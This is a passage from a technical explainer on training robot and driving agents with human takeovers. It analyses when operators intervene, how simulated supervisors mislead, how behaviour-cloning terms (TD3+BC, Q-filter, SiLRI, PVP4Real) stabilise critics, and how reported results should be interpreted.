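Slow reactions could produce the same pattern, since someone who notices a bad movement immediately but needs half a second to respond will take over after several steps of decline. The study protocol may also have contributed, because participants were there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Whatever the reason for the delay, the robot's last action before a takeover is often not the one that caused the problem, yet RLIF gives that action the whole penalty.

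### Corrections help, but not reliably

Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, which is barely more than half at the low end.

Whole takeovers also went worse than one might expect from experienced operators. In 83.0% of them, the robot made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success than when the takeover began. The average suboptimality score was 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for actions in ordinary demonstrations. Some gap is unsurprising, because takeovers often start from more awkward positions than demonstrations do.

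The figure of 3.16 is hard to take literally, though. The score assumes ideal behaviour after the scored action, so wasting one step with 20 steps remaining should score only about 1.05. An average above 3 would require many corrections to be disastrous or to happen just before success. The critic may instead be undervaluing actions that differ from the reference policy's. The progress scores are probably more trustworthy, since they compare the states a person reached and don't depend on the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions.

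Some corrections may also have scored badly because the person's plan differed from the agent's. The humans and the fully trained agents both succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of attempts, but in the same states the trained agents chose different actions, which the critic rated at least as highly. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the two used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Both solutions earn the same reward, and a supervisor can't see which one the agent is learning. An agent that copies a grasp from the left while learning to grasp from the right could end up reaching for the middle.

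People's actions are also more reliable in some parts of a task than in others. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, which introduces a method called SiLRI, measured how much people's actions varied across 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time but were inconsistent in the parts that needed high precision, which are also the parts where a robot is most likely to need help.

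### Why simulated supervisors can mislead

Experiments with people are expensive, and Xue, An and Yan note that human behaviour can differ greatly from one trial to the next. Many researchers therefore use a simulated expert, in which a pretrained policy supplies the corrections and a rule determines when they happen. In their simulated experiments with RLIF, Luo and colleagues used a rule that compares the value of the agent's current action with the value of the expert's, but the human study suggests that people don't decide when to intervene this way.

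The rule that decides when a simulated supervisor intervenes can change which method appears best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ran the same algorithms with different simulated supervisors, the action-comparison rule favoured HG-DAgger. HIL-SERL did better when the supervisor intervened at random than when it compared actions. A researcher who tested only one rule could pick a method that does poorly with real people.

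Their alternative, the progress-aware model, uses the change in the reference policy's value estimate over the last $k$ steps. The simulated supervisor intervenes with probability $\alpha$ if the change is below a threshold $\delta$, and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. The researchers set both probabilities from how often people intervened, then chose the $k$ and $\delta$ that best predicted real takeovers, which were nine steps and −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the chance of a takeover changes only when the estimated value falls far enough, not when it merely plateaus. The fitted model therefore responds more to setbacks than to the stalled progress that motivated it.

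When the simulated supervisor steps in, its corrections come from a partly trained policy that succeeds about 50% to 70% of the time. The length of each takeover comes from the human recordings, excluding the longest quarter.

The model predicts individual takeovers poorly. On human data held out for testing, it caught 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened. The action-comparison rule caught 45%, and 11.4% of its predictions were correct. Random guesses would be correct about 8.4% of the time.

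The progress-aware model did much better at ranking algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, for 48 runs. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the test with each simulated supervisor. The ranking with the progress-aware model matched the ranking with real users exactly, for a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0, the highest possible.

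That result comes from a single ranking of six algorithms. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking would lower the correlation to 0.94, so the perfect score could depend on one close result. Close results were likely, because HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, and two other entries were Q-OIL with and without behaviour cloning. The tasks also came from the same simulated benchmark as the data used to develop the model. A perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck, since random ordering would produce it once in 720 tries, but this test doesn't show whether the model would rank other algorithms correctly on a car or a real robot.

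### The controls change the corrections

The device a person steers with also affects what the agent learns. HACO, for example, failed with gamepad users, who pushed the stick to its limits. Each key press on a keyboard changes the steering or acceleration only slightly, so extreme values are rarer. The results below are from training runs of 40,000 steps by Peng and colleagues.

| Device | HACO: share of steps under human control | HACO: crashes in training | PVP: share of steps under human control | PVP: crashes in training |
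|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 53% | 42 | 26% | 12 |
| Gamepad | 71% | 55 | 19% | 21 |
| Keyboard | 48% | 130 | 37% | 76 |

The gamepad required the most human control with HACO and the least with PVP, and PVP's most successful agent was trained with the gamepad. Full-lock steering therefore does not harm every algorithm. The keyboard runs had the most crashes with both methods, perhaps because steering in small increments makes it harder to swerve in time. Most of these figures appear to come from single runs, so differences between drivers could explain some of the gaps.

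Robots with more joints are harder to take over smoothly. Teegavarapu and colleagues removed rotation from their simulated controls so that participants could respond quickly and consistently. Because humanoid robots are hard to take over smoothly, *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad data. It cites earlier work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, avoid such jumps by tracking how far the operator's hand moves after they press a trigger, so its starting position doesn't matter.

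### Jitter, stress and attention

An agent's behaviour also affects its supervisor. Peng and colleagues removed random exploration from PVP mainly because participants found noisy agents exhausting to monitor and correct. Noisy agents also cause more takeovers, which a tired person is likely to handle less well.

Five students, all licensed drivers with video-game experience, trained an agent with each of four methods and then rated the method from 1 to 5. On stress, where a higher score meant more relaxed, PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. PVP also scored highest for doing what the participants intended, with 4.8, compared with 4.0 for IWR and 3.0 for the other two.

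Xue, An and Yan asked similar questions about AGSA, the method in which a trained gate calls for the human. This time, lower scores were better:

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Need to stay focused | Anxiety | Agent's performance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | Human | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| RLIF | Human | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Failure detection | Network that imitates human takeovers | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
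| AGSA | Trained gate | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Participants thought failure detection produced the worst agent, yet they found it nearly as undemanding as AGSA. Most of the relief therefore seems to come from not having to keep watch. Xue, An and Yan add that people feel less stress when they aren't directly responsible for accidents, though this would not apply to someone sitting in the car.

Participants found PVP the most relaxing method in its own study but fairly stressful in AGSA's. The conditions differed considerably. AGSA's participants had little or no experience of the driving simulator, and the researchers added random delays and speed changes to imitate remote operation. People also judge a method against the others they have tried, and none of the methods in PVP's study let participants look away.

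Sessions lasted up to an hour for PVP and half an hour for AGSA, with at least three hours' rest afterwards. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how well people would supervise a robot for a full working day.

### When should an operator step in?

The SiLRI researchers found that intervening at every minor mistake slowed training, because the agent came to rely on help. They wrote a procedure for their operators:

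1. Control the robot completely for the first three to five attempts, and finish the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in on the next attempt at the earliest point where the error began.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

Letting the robot fail lets it try other actions and see the results, which matters most for methods that depend heavily on a critic, such as HIL-SERL and ConRFT. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can follow the procedure strictly, and they base it on experience, not a controlled comparison. The procedure also relies on fixed limits that keep the arm inside a safe area. In a car, leaving the agent alone after a severe deviation could cause a crash. Peng and colleagues told their drivers to do almost the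 opposite and take over whenever they sensed danger, saw a traffic violation or would have driven differently.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether people should intervene before anything goes wrong. Their operators wore a headset that drew the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds over the real workspace, and took over if the path looked bad. For comparison, operators without the headset watched the robot and stepped in when an error occurred or seemed likely. Operators provided five episodes of corrections per task with each approach.

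With plain behaviour cloning, early intervention did not consistently raise the success rate. It stayed at 56% for picking up a banana, fell from 48% to 40% for folding a towel, and rose from 24% to 28% for a cooking task and from 20% to 36% for putting a lemon in a drawer. Each rate comes from 25 test trials, so the drop for the towel was only two trials. The agents did make about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. An agent that learns from late corrections sees many recoveries and starts to make them when nothing has gone wrong.

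When Jiang and colleagues trained the agent to prefer each correction over the plan the operator had rejected, early corrections produced success rates 8 to 32 percentage points higher than late ones on all four tasks. Mixing early and late corrections reduced this method's success rate to between 0% and 20%, but gave cloning its best results on every task. The best time to intervene therefore depends partly on how the agent will learn from the correction, which an operator can't judge by watching the robot.

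## How does behaviour-cloning regularisation keep training stable?

Many methods that have a critic also train the actor to copy people's corrections, even though those corrections are often worse than the actions a well-trained critic would favour. This is because the critic also makes errors, especially early in training, and copying even a mediocre person limits how much those errors harm the actor.

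Researchers use "divergence" for two different failures. In one, the critic's value estimates climb far above any reward the agent could collect. In the other, the policy drifts towards actions that the recorded data don't cover. Drift often causes the first failure, but a policy can also drift and get worse while every value estimate looks plausible.

### How one overrated action spreads

The root of the problem is what Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call extrapolation error. A critic outputs a value for any action, including actions that never appear in the replay buffer. For those, the value is a guess, and training favours the guesses that are too high:

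1. The critic overrates an action that nobody has tried in state $s'$.
2. The actor moves towards that action.
3. The TD target for the previous step is $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the actor's choice, so the target now contains the inflated value. Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping.
4. The critic raises its value for the recorded action that led to $s'$. Networks generalise, so the values of similar states and actions rise too, possibly including the one that was too high to begin with.

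Suppose, using invented numbers, that raising the value of the recorded action by 1 also raises the value of the untried action by 1.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error grows by a factor of $0.99 \times 1.05$, or about 1.04, each time round the loop. After 100 rounds it is about 48 times as large. If the buffer had contained the untried action, the critic would also have trained on what followed it, which would have kept its value down.

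The actor learns to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates and to avoid those it underestimates, so random errors push the targets upwards even when the critic's estimates aren't too high on average.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hopping robot with DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 developed. They trained two agents side by side on identical data, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In a second experiment, an agent was trained on a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon switched to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged quickly, and it failed to learn the task. The quality of the expert's data did not prevent this because the data contained very little information about what happens after other actions.

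An agent that controls the robot can correct these errors. It tries the overrated action, and when the result is worse than the critic estimated, the critic lowers its estimate. An agent that trains under supervision also chooses its own actions much of the time, so one might expect it to correct the errors too.

Takeovers, however, prevent some of the agent's actions from being tried, so the critic can't learn from their results. If the critic overrates the drifting car's rejected action of +0.1, no outcome corrects the error for as long as the human keeps stepping in. The critic therefore has the least evidence about the agent's actions in the states where those actions are worst. PVP partly fills this gap by labelling rejected actions −1, but a method that learns only from a task reward has no such label.

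Other techniques can also keep training stable. HIL-SERL uses normalisation and a large ensemble of critics instead of behaviour cloning. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this reduces overestimation before any cloning term restricts the actor.

### Adding the human's action to the actor's loss

In its simplest form, BC regularisation trains the actor to minimise

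$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s, \pi(s)) + \lambda\,\big(\pi(s) - a_{\text{human}}\big)^2\right].$$

The first part of the actor's loss falls when the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. The second part grows with the squared distance between the actor's action and the human's action in the same state. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The cloning term doesn't change the critic's loss, but it affects the TD target, because the actor supplies $a'$. Keeping the actor near recorded actions interrupts the loop at step 2, since the targets then rely on values that can be checked against the data.

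This loss comes from TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed dataset, with no chance to try anything out. They put the weight on the other term, so the actor maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}.$$

In this version a larger $\lambda$ means *less* imitation. $Q$ is divided by its average size in each batch because the two terms have different scales. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance in each dimension is at most 4, whereas the size of $Q$ depends on the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would leave the task unchanged but make $Q$ 100 times as large, so without the division the cloning term would have almost no effect. Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout, equivalent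 to a cloning weight of 0.4 once $Q$ has an average size of 1.

The division also preserves the cloning term's share of the loss if the critic's estimates start to diverge. But the divisor depends on the size of the values, not on how much they differ between actions. Suppose a task never ends and someone adds one point to the reward at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every value rises by 100, so the program divides by a larger number and the critic's preferences between actions count for less, even though the best action hasn't changed.

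On 15 datasets from simulated walking, running and hopping robots, TD3+BC had a total score of 979, compared with 595 for cloning alone. The best competing method scored 975 and took more than three times as long to train. Without the cloning term, TD3+BC performed poorly on everything except some of the datasets from random behaviour. Changing $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 made almost no difference, while values of 1 and 4 worsened results on a few tasks.

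The cloning term can prevent collapse, but the resulting agent may still be inconsistent. Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline method they examined, including their own, produced agents whose results varied widely from one episode to the next and depended on when training stopped. Agents trained online with TD3 had this problem far less.

Every state in an offline dataset has a recorded action that the cloning term can pull the actor towards, but in training with takeovers, methods usually apply the term only to the steps the human controlled. In other states, it constrains the actor only to the extent that what the actor learns from those steps generalises.

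### What copying costs

Consider a delivery robot whose best speed on some stretch of pavement is 1 metre per second. The human supervisor is cautious and always drives at 0.4. If the critic is exactly right, with $Q = -(a-1)^2$, the actor minimises

$$(a-1)^2 + \lambda\,(a-0.4)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{1 + 0.4\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Now suppose the critic wrongly rates 2 metres per second highest, perhaps because nobody has ever driven that fast there. The 1 in the numerator then becomes a 2. The table gives the speed the actor learns in each case and how much true value it loses compared with driving at 1 metre per second.

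| $\lambda$ | Speed, accurate critic | Value lost | Speed, mistaken critic | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.47 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

With an accurate critic, the cloning term only does harm. At $\lambda = 5$ the robot moves at half its best speed, and more training won't fix this because a speed of 0.5 minimises the training loss. With a mistaken critic, the same weight recovers almost nine-tenths of the performance lost to the critic's error. The ideal weight in that case is about 1.7, where the critic's error and the human's cancel, but nobody could know this in advance.

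The behaviour-cloning term that stabilises training also teaches the agent the human's mistakes. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes the task as finding a weight for this term that stops overestimation from spreading and still lets the agent improve on its data. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose a small fixed weight of about 0.1 for Q-OIL because people's corrections are flawed but still guide the agent better than random exploration does. A weight from one method can't be reused in another unless the two critics' values have a similar scale.

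### Does it work in practice?

The clearest evidence of late collapse comes from Cycle-of-Learning, a method older than TD3+BC. In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) used it to train an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. The actor and critic first learned from recorded human landings. The agent then practised with a task reward, while a quarter of every batch still came from the recordings. Both stages used a loss that combined Q-learning with cloning. A person can also add takeovers to the recordings, but the reported tests relied on demonstrations.

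Without the cloning term, the agent did as well as the full method for the first few hundred thousand steps. Then it got steadily worse, with several sudden collapses. Its reward averaged −106 over training, compared with 262 for the full method. The human landings were still in the buffer, so good data alone was not enough to keep training stable.

Copying the human only at the start didn't work either. An agent that cloned the recordings and then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning averaged −57. An agent that skipped the first stage but kept the cloning term during practice averaged 253, close to the full method. Goecks and colleagues ran each version only three times, and the average for the version without cloning has a standard error of 197, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The pattern of early success and late collapse is more informative, since we would expect it if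 errors in the critic build up over time.

#### Copying in short bursts

A policy can also forget what a person taught it without a runaway critic. In *Teaching Bimanual dexterous manipulations with Interactive Demonstrations and Reinforcement Learning*, Du (2023) trained a pair of simulated robot hands with PPO. This algorithm learns from the actions its current policy has just taken, so it depends much less on guesses about untried actions. The agents still gradually lost the later parts of what they had copied from demonstrations.

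Du's method, IBC-RL, uses cloning in short bursts instead of a permanent cloning term. A person divides the task into subtasks, such as reaching for a pair of scissors and then opening them. The agent clones demonstrations at the start of each subtask, and again whenever its average reward stops rising. Between bursts it learns from the task reward alone, which gives it a chance to unlearn the demonstrators' mistakes. It learned to open the scissors in about 3,000 training rounds, compared with 6,000 for PPO alone.

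The demonstrations came from a hand-tracking sensor and were full of noise and unnecessary movements, so each burst also did some damage. The agent needed more than 500 rounds to recover after copying a flawed demonstration of the whole task, but only 100 to 200 after copying demonstrations of a single subtask. Copying gave no early advantage when demonstrators closed a pair of doors by pushing on the panels but the reward required the hands to be on the handles.

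#### Real robots

Res-HIL applies the TD3+BC loss to live human corrections. It freezes a policy cloned from demonstrations and trains a second network to adjust that policy's actions. If the frozen policy proposed +0.1 for the drifting car and the human steered −0.5, the cloning term would pull the adjustment towards −0.6. Without this term, Res-HIL reached only 20% success after 30 minutes on the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, which normally took 20 minutes to train.

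That result concerns speed at least as much as stability, because the agent may just have needed longer to find the right corrections by itself. The SiLRI results also suggest an effect on speed. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that training without the cloning term reached a similar result about 13 minutes later. Runs this short would also miss a slow decline like the one in the spacecraft task.

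Some of the benefit may come from where episodes start rather than from the cloning loss. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) describes a project that added a TD3+BC term to a robot's training. To apply the term, the researchers had to start episodes from states along recorded trajectories, and they came to suspect that these starting states were what helped. They eventually shifted their effort from cloning to choosing starting states, which proved crucial. It is similarly unclear which part of a human takeover helps, because a person who frees a stuck arm both demonstrates an action and moves the arm to a more useful position.

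#### A case where it failed

Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, describe a policy that collapsed despite a cloning penalty. Their agent chose drug doses for a simulated tumour. A policy cloned from a near-optimal controller cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. When they continued training it with the widely used Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, the cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates. They then added a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, but the policy still collapsed at all three weights they tried (0.1, 1 and 10).

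The critic from a collapsed run assigned a higher value to the collapsed policy's dose than to the correct one in 96% of states along the path to a cure. The average difference was only 1.26, in a task where a cure earned a reward of 10,000. A critic can therefore ruin a policy without its value estimates diverging, if it repeatedly ranks two similar actions in the wrong order.

The penalty may have been too weak to prevent this. When a dose is off by a tenth of the allowed range, the penalty is well under 1 even at the largest weight. Unlike in TD3+BC, the penalty also did not scale with $Q$. A much larger weight would presumably have stopped the policy from drifting, but by turning it back into a clone. The experiment also had no supervisor to step in when the doses started to go wrong.

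### PVP4Real

PVP4Real is the method with which Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a delivery robot without a reward. It keeps PVP's critic, with its labels of +1 and −1 and its reward-free TD loss, and adds a cloning term to the actor:

$$J(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\phi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[I(s)\,\log \pi_\phi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)\right].$$

The second part penalises the actor for giving the human's action a low probability, and $I(s)$ limits this penalty to steps the human controlled. On its own, the penalty would be HG-DAgger's objective. If the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty equals the squared distance to the human's action divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant, so it has the same form as the loss in the speed example. The objective has no separate $\lambda$ and no rescaling. Rescaling is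 less necessary because PVP's labels already pull the critic's values towards a fixed range.

Those labels keep the values of labelled actions from diverging, but they don't determine how the critic rates any other action. At 0.8 metres, the drifting car's critic learns that steering −0.5 is worth +1 and that +0.1 is worth −1. If the network extended a straight line through those two points, steering −1.0 would be worth about 2.7. The actor would then swerve harder than the human ever did, and no reward would correct it. A further takeover could label the swerve as bad, but the cloning term pulls the actor back towards −0.5 without one, which could plausibly save human effort.

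#### The comparison with PVP

Peng and colleagues tested this in the MetaDrive driving simulator with a simulated expert. The expert was a policy trained for 20 million steps that reached its destination in about 80% of drives and crashed in about 10%. EGPO's probability test, with a threshold of 0.05, determined when the expert took over. The researchers trained agents with each method for 40,000 steps, using eight random seeds, then tested them in new scenes without the expert.

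PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO and EIL, with less expert control. Peng and colleagues report that it also needed less expert control than PVP, but they do not claim any other advantage over PVP, such as better driving or fewer training collapses.

The cloning term probably caused the reduction in takeovers, since it is the main difference between the two methods. But the reduction is hard to interpret, because the expert's gate checks whether the agent agrees with the expert, which is what the cloning term trains it to do. Takeovers would fall even if the agent's driving had not improved. They might not fall under a human supervisor who tolerates a different but equally safe line through a bend.

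The test also used only one expert. Peng and colleagues designed the cloning term on the assumption that human actions are optimal, but this expert fails one drive in five. Because they didn't compare better and worse experts, their results can't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as the corrections get worse.

#### Two robots in 15 minutes

Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and delays took up the rest of the 15 minutes. In the navigation task, the delivery robot had to travel along a 20-metre corridor using only colour and depth images. It had to avoid obstacles and people, and stop if someone stepped in front of it. In the person-following task, each robot had to stay about 4 metres behind a walking person. An existing detector located the person in the camera image. A trial failed if the robot lost the person, came within 1 metre of them or fell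 more than 5 metres behind.

For comparison, Peng and colleagues cloned about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Robot and task | Test | Cloning alone | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, navigation | Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| | Static obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| | Moving person | 45% | 90% |
| | Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, following | Straight | 100% | 100% |
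| | Left curve | 60% | 80% |
| | Right curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot, following | Straight | 80% | 100% |
| | Left curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Right curve | 100% | 100% |
| | Sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| | Sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

The cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. The sharp turn was its hardest test. The person never made that turn during training and could leave the camera's view while making it, which rarely happened in the demonstrations. PVP4Real's training included more such states because the robot made its own mistakes and a person corrected them.

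These differences are large for so little training, but they compare a complete interactive method with copying from a fixed recording. PVP4Real also had takeovers, value labels and TD learning, any of which could account for the gains. Peng and colleagues did not train either robot with plain PVP, so the robot results do not separate the cloning term's contribution from the rest.

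## How strongly should the agent follow a human who is sometimes wrong?

A fixed cloning weight gives every correction the same influence throughout training. A weight large enough to limit the effect of the critic's early errors holds the agent back later. One remedy is to reduce the weight as training goes on. More selective methods set it separately for each state, which requires some way to tell good corrections from bad ones.

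### Reducing the weight over time

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations, then trains it by reinforcement learning with an extra imitation term that gradually fades away. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, reduce the term in a straight line. If training lasts $T$ steps, the actor at step $t$ minimises

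$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\lVert \pi(s) - a_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 - \frac{t}{T}\,Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

The reference action $a_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a policy cloned from 100 demonstrations. The agent shifts from only imitating that policy at the start to only following the critic by the end.

The demonstrations were poor. For a simulated hammering task, more than half showed the person failing to drive in the nail. The agent still scored 9,327 on that task, compared with 1,861 for a cloned policy and 2,628 for TD3 without demonstrations.

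*SCAPE* (2021) points out two weaknesses in a schedule like this. Nobody knows in advance how much the agent should depend on the demonstrations at each stage, and even with a smaller weight, the agent still copies the bad actions along with the good ones.

Takeovers add a third problem because they continue throughout training. Under the straight-line schedule, a correction three-quarters of the way through training gets a quarter of the weight of one at the start. That makes little sense if the agent has just reached a new part of the task and needs help with it.

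*EaDex* (2026), a method for training dexterous robot hands, ties the schedule to progress instead. It multiplies the imitation weights by a factor below 1 only when the hand has consistently made stable contact with the object, and it never lets them fall below a set minimum, so a hand that learns slowly keeps its guidance longer. But the weights are the same in every state, so a hand that has mastered grasping also gets less guidance on whatever comes next.

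### Copying only where the critic rates the human higher

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, let the critic decide which actions to copy. Their rule, the Q-filter, applies the cloning loss to a recorded action only if the critic rates it above the action the agent would choose now:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big].$$

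The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Cloning stops in each state once the agent outperforms its demonstrator there, and continues in the other states.

In the delivery robot example, the best speed is 1 metre per second, but the cautious supervisor always drives at 0.4. Once the agent drives at 0.8, an accurate critic values its action at −0.04 and the human's at −0.36. The filter then drops the human's action, and the agent can speed up to 1.

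Now suppose the critic wrongly rates 2 metres per second highest. It gives the agent's speed of 1.5 a value of −0.25 and the human's action a value of −2.56, so the filter drops the human's action again, but this time the agent needed it. The Q-filter relies on the critic to decide when to copy the human, although the main reason for copying is that the critic can be wrong.

Nair and colleagues used the filter to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks from 100 demonstrations. Rewarded only for a finished tower, the agent stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for cloning alone. Without the filter, it learned this task more slowly. On taller towers, where the arm received a reward for each block, the filter gave mixed results. Nair and colleagues suggest that the agent relied less on demonstrations there, so bad ones did less harm. They could run each version only once or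 twice on those towers, which is too few to tell whether the filter helps there.

When Liu and colleagues replaced their decaying weight with a Q-filter, scores fell on all three simulated walking and running robots they tested, from 4,704 to 1,810, from 7,602 to 1,631, and from 4,065 to 3,156. They suspect that early errors in the critic switched off useful guidance, and that the filter offers no smooth transition from imitation to reinforcement learning. The demonstrations for these robots came from partly trained policies, so the comparison provides little evidence about the kinds of mistakes people make.

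The abrupt switch is a problem in its own right. When the two values are close, a tiny change in the critic can turn cloning on or off, and *SCAPE* warns that the resulting gradients can oscillate and keep the policy from converging. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance $\epsilon$, so that cloning stops only if the agent's action looks clearly better:

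$$Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) > Q(s,\pi(s)) - \epsilon\,\lvert Q(s,\pi(s))\rvert.$$

If the critic gives the agent's action 0.80 and the human's 0.75, the original filter stops the agent from copying the human. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold drops to 0.72 and copying continues. This tolerance protects against small errors in the critic, but the delivery robot's critic was wrong by far more than that.

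### SiLRI: following people where they are consistent

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* introduces SiLRI, a method that uses the human's consistency, rather than the critic, to judge corrections. The agent should stay close to the human's actions in states where people do nearly the same thing every time, and rely more on the critic where their actions vary widely.

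SiLRI fits a network $\beta$ to the human's demonstrations and takeovers. For each state, the network outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over actions, with mean $\beta(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\beta(s)$. Training then aims for the highest reward subject to a limit in every state:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s) \;\text{ for all } s.$$

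The constant $\kappa$ sets how tight the limit is. A small $\sigma_\beta$ keeps the agent near the human's average action, and a large one lets it explore more.

#### How the weight adjusts itself

The standard way to enforce a limit during optimisation is to charge a price for breaking it. That price is called a Lagrange multiplier. SiLRI has a separate network that outputs a price $\lambda(s)$ for each state, and the price serves as the cloning weight in the actor's loss:

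$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big].$$

Dividing by $\lambda(s)+1$ stops a large multiplier from producing huge updates. When $\lambda(s)$ is 4, the critic's term gets 20% of the weight and imitation gets 80%. When it is 0.3, the critic's term gets 77% and imitation gets 23%.

The multiplier network learns by minimising

$$-\lambda(s)\Big(\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2 - \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s) - c\Big).$$

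If the agent is too far from the human, the bracketed term is positive, so minimizing the loss raises $\lambda(s)$. Once the agent is within the limit, the term is negative and $\lambda(s)$ falls towards zero. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 6, the number of action dimensions, and added a constant $c = 0.1$ to loosen the limit slightly.

Suppose the agent's action differs from the human's average action by 0.4 in each of the six dimensions, so the squared distance is $6 \times 0.16 = 0.96$. If the human is consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each dimension, the tolerance is $6 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The distance exceeds it, so the penalty weight rises. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the tolerance is 1.9 and the penalty weight falls.

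These tolerances are looser than the limit derived in theory. The researchers derive that limit by capping the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For Gaussian policies, the derivation limits the squared distance to $\kappa\sigma_\beta^2$, whereas the training loss allows $\kappa\sigma_\beta + c$. With the same $\kappa$ and a standard deviation of 0.05, the two limits are 0.015 and 0.4. The limit used in training is therefore a practical choice that the derivation doesn't justify.

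Two details keep training stable. The multiplier has no upper limit and can rise quickly while the agent is outside the tolerance, so its network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others. The network $\beta$ gets 50 updates only when 50 new human steps have arrived. If it trained constantly, its standard deviation could shrink to almost nothing, and the agent would have to treat the human as perfectly consistent. So $\sigma_\beta$ depends on how long the network has trained as well as on how consistent the person is.

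In a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1, then fell and settled around 0.3. The agent therefore mostly imitated at first and mostly followed the critic later, without a hand-written schedule.

#### The Close Trashbin ablation

Without its cloning term, SiLRI took about 13 minutes longer to converge in a test where a robot arm learned to close the lid of a bin. The researchers tried two other changes in the same test:

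- With a fixed weight of 0.5, the robot closed the bin by itself after ten minutes, as early as with full SiLRI, but then got worse as more flawed corrections came in.
- Without the critic's term, the robot had some success at around ten minutes but did much worse overall.

The fixed-weight result shows why adaptation matters. The agent without cloning also learned from takeovers, through its replay buffer, and its performance did not decline. The later damage therefore probably came from cloning the corrections, not from having them in the replay buffer.

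The ablation covers only one task. It compares SiLRI's weight, which varies both over time and between states, with a fixed weight, but not with a single weight that fades for all states together. Such a weight might have prevented the decline just as well. The published multiplier curves don't resolve this either, because they average over each training batch and so hide any differences between states.

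#### People can be consistently wrong

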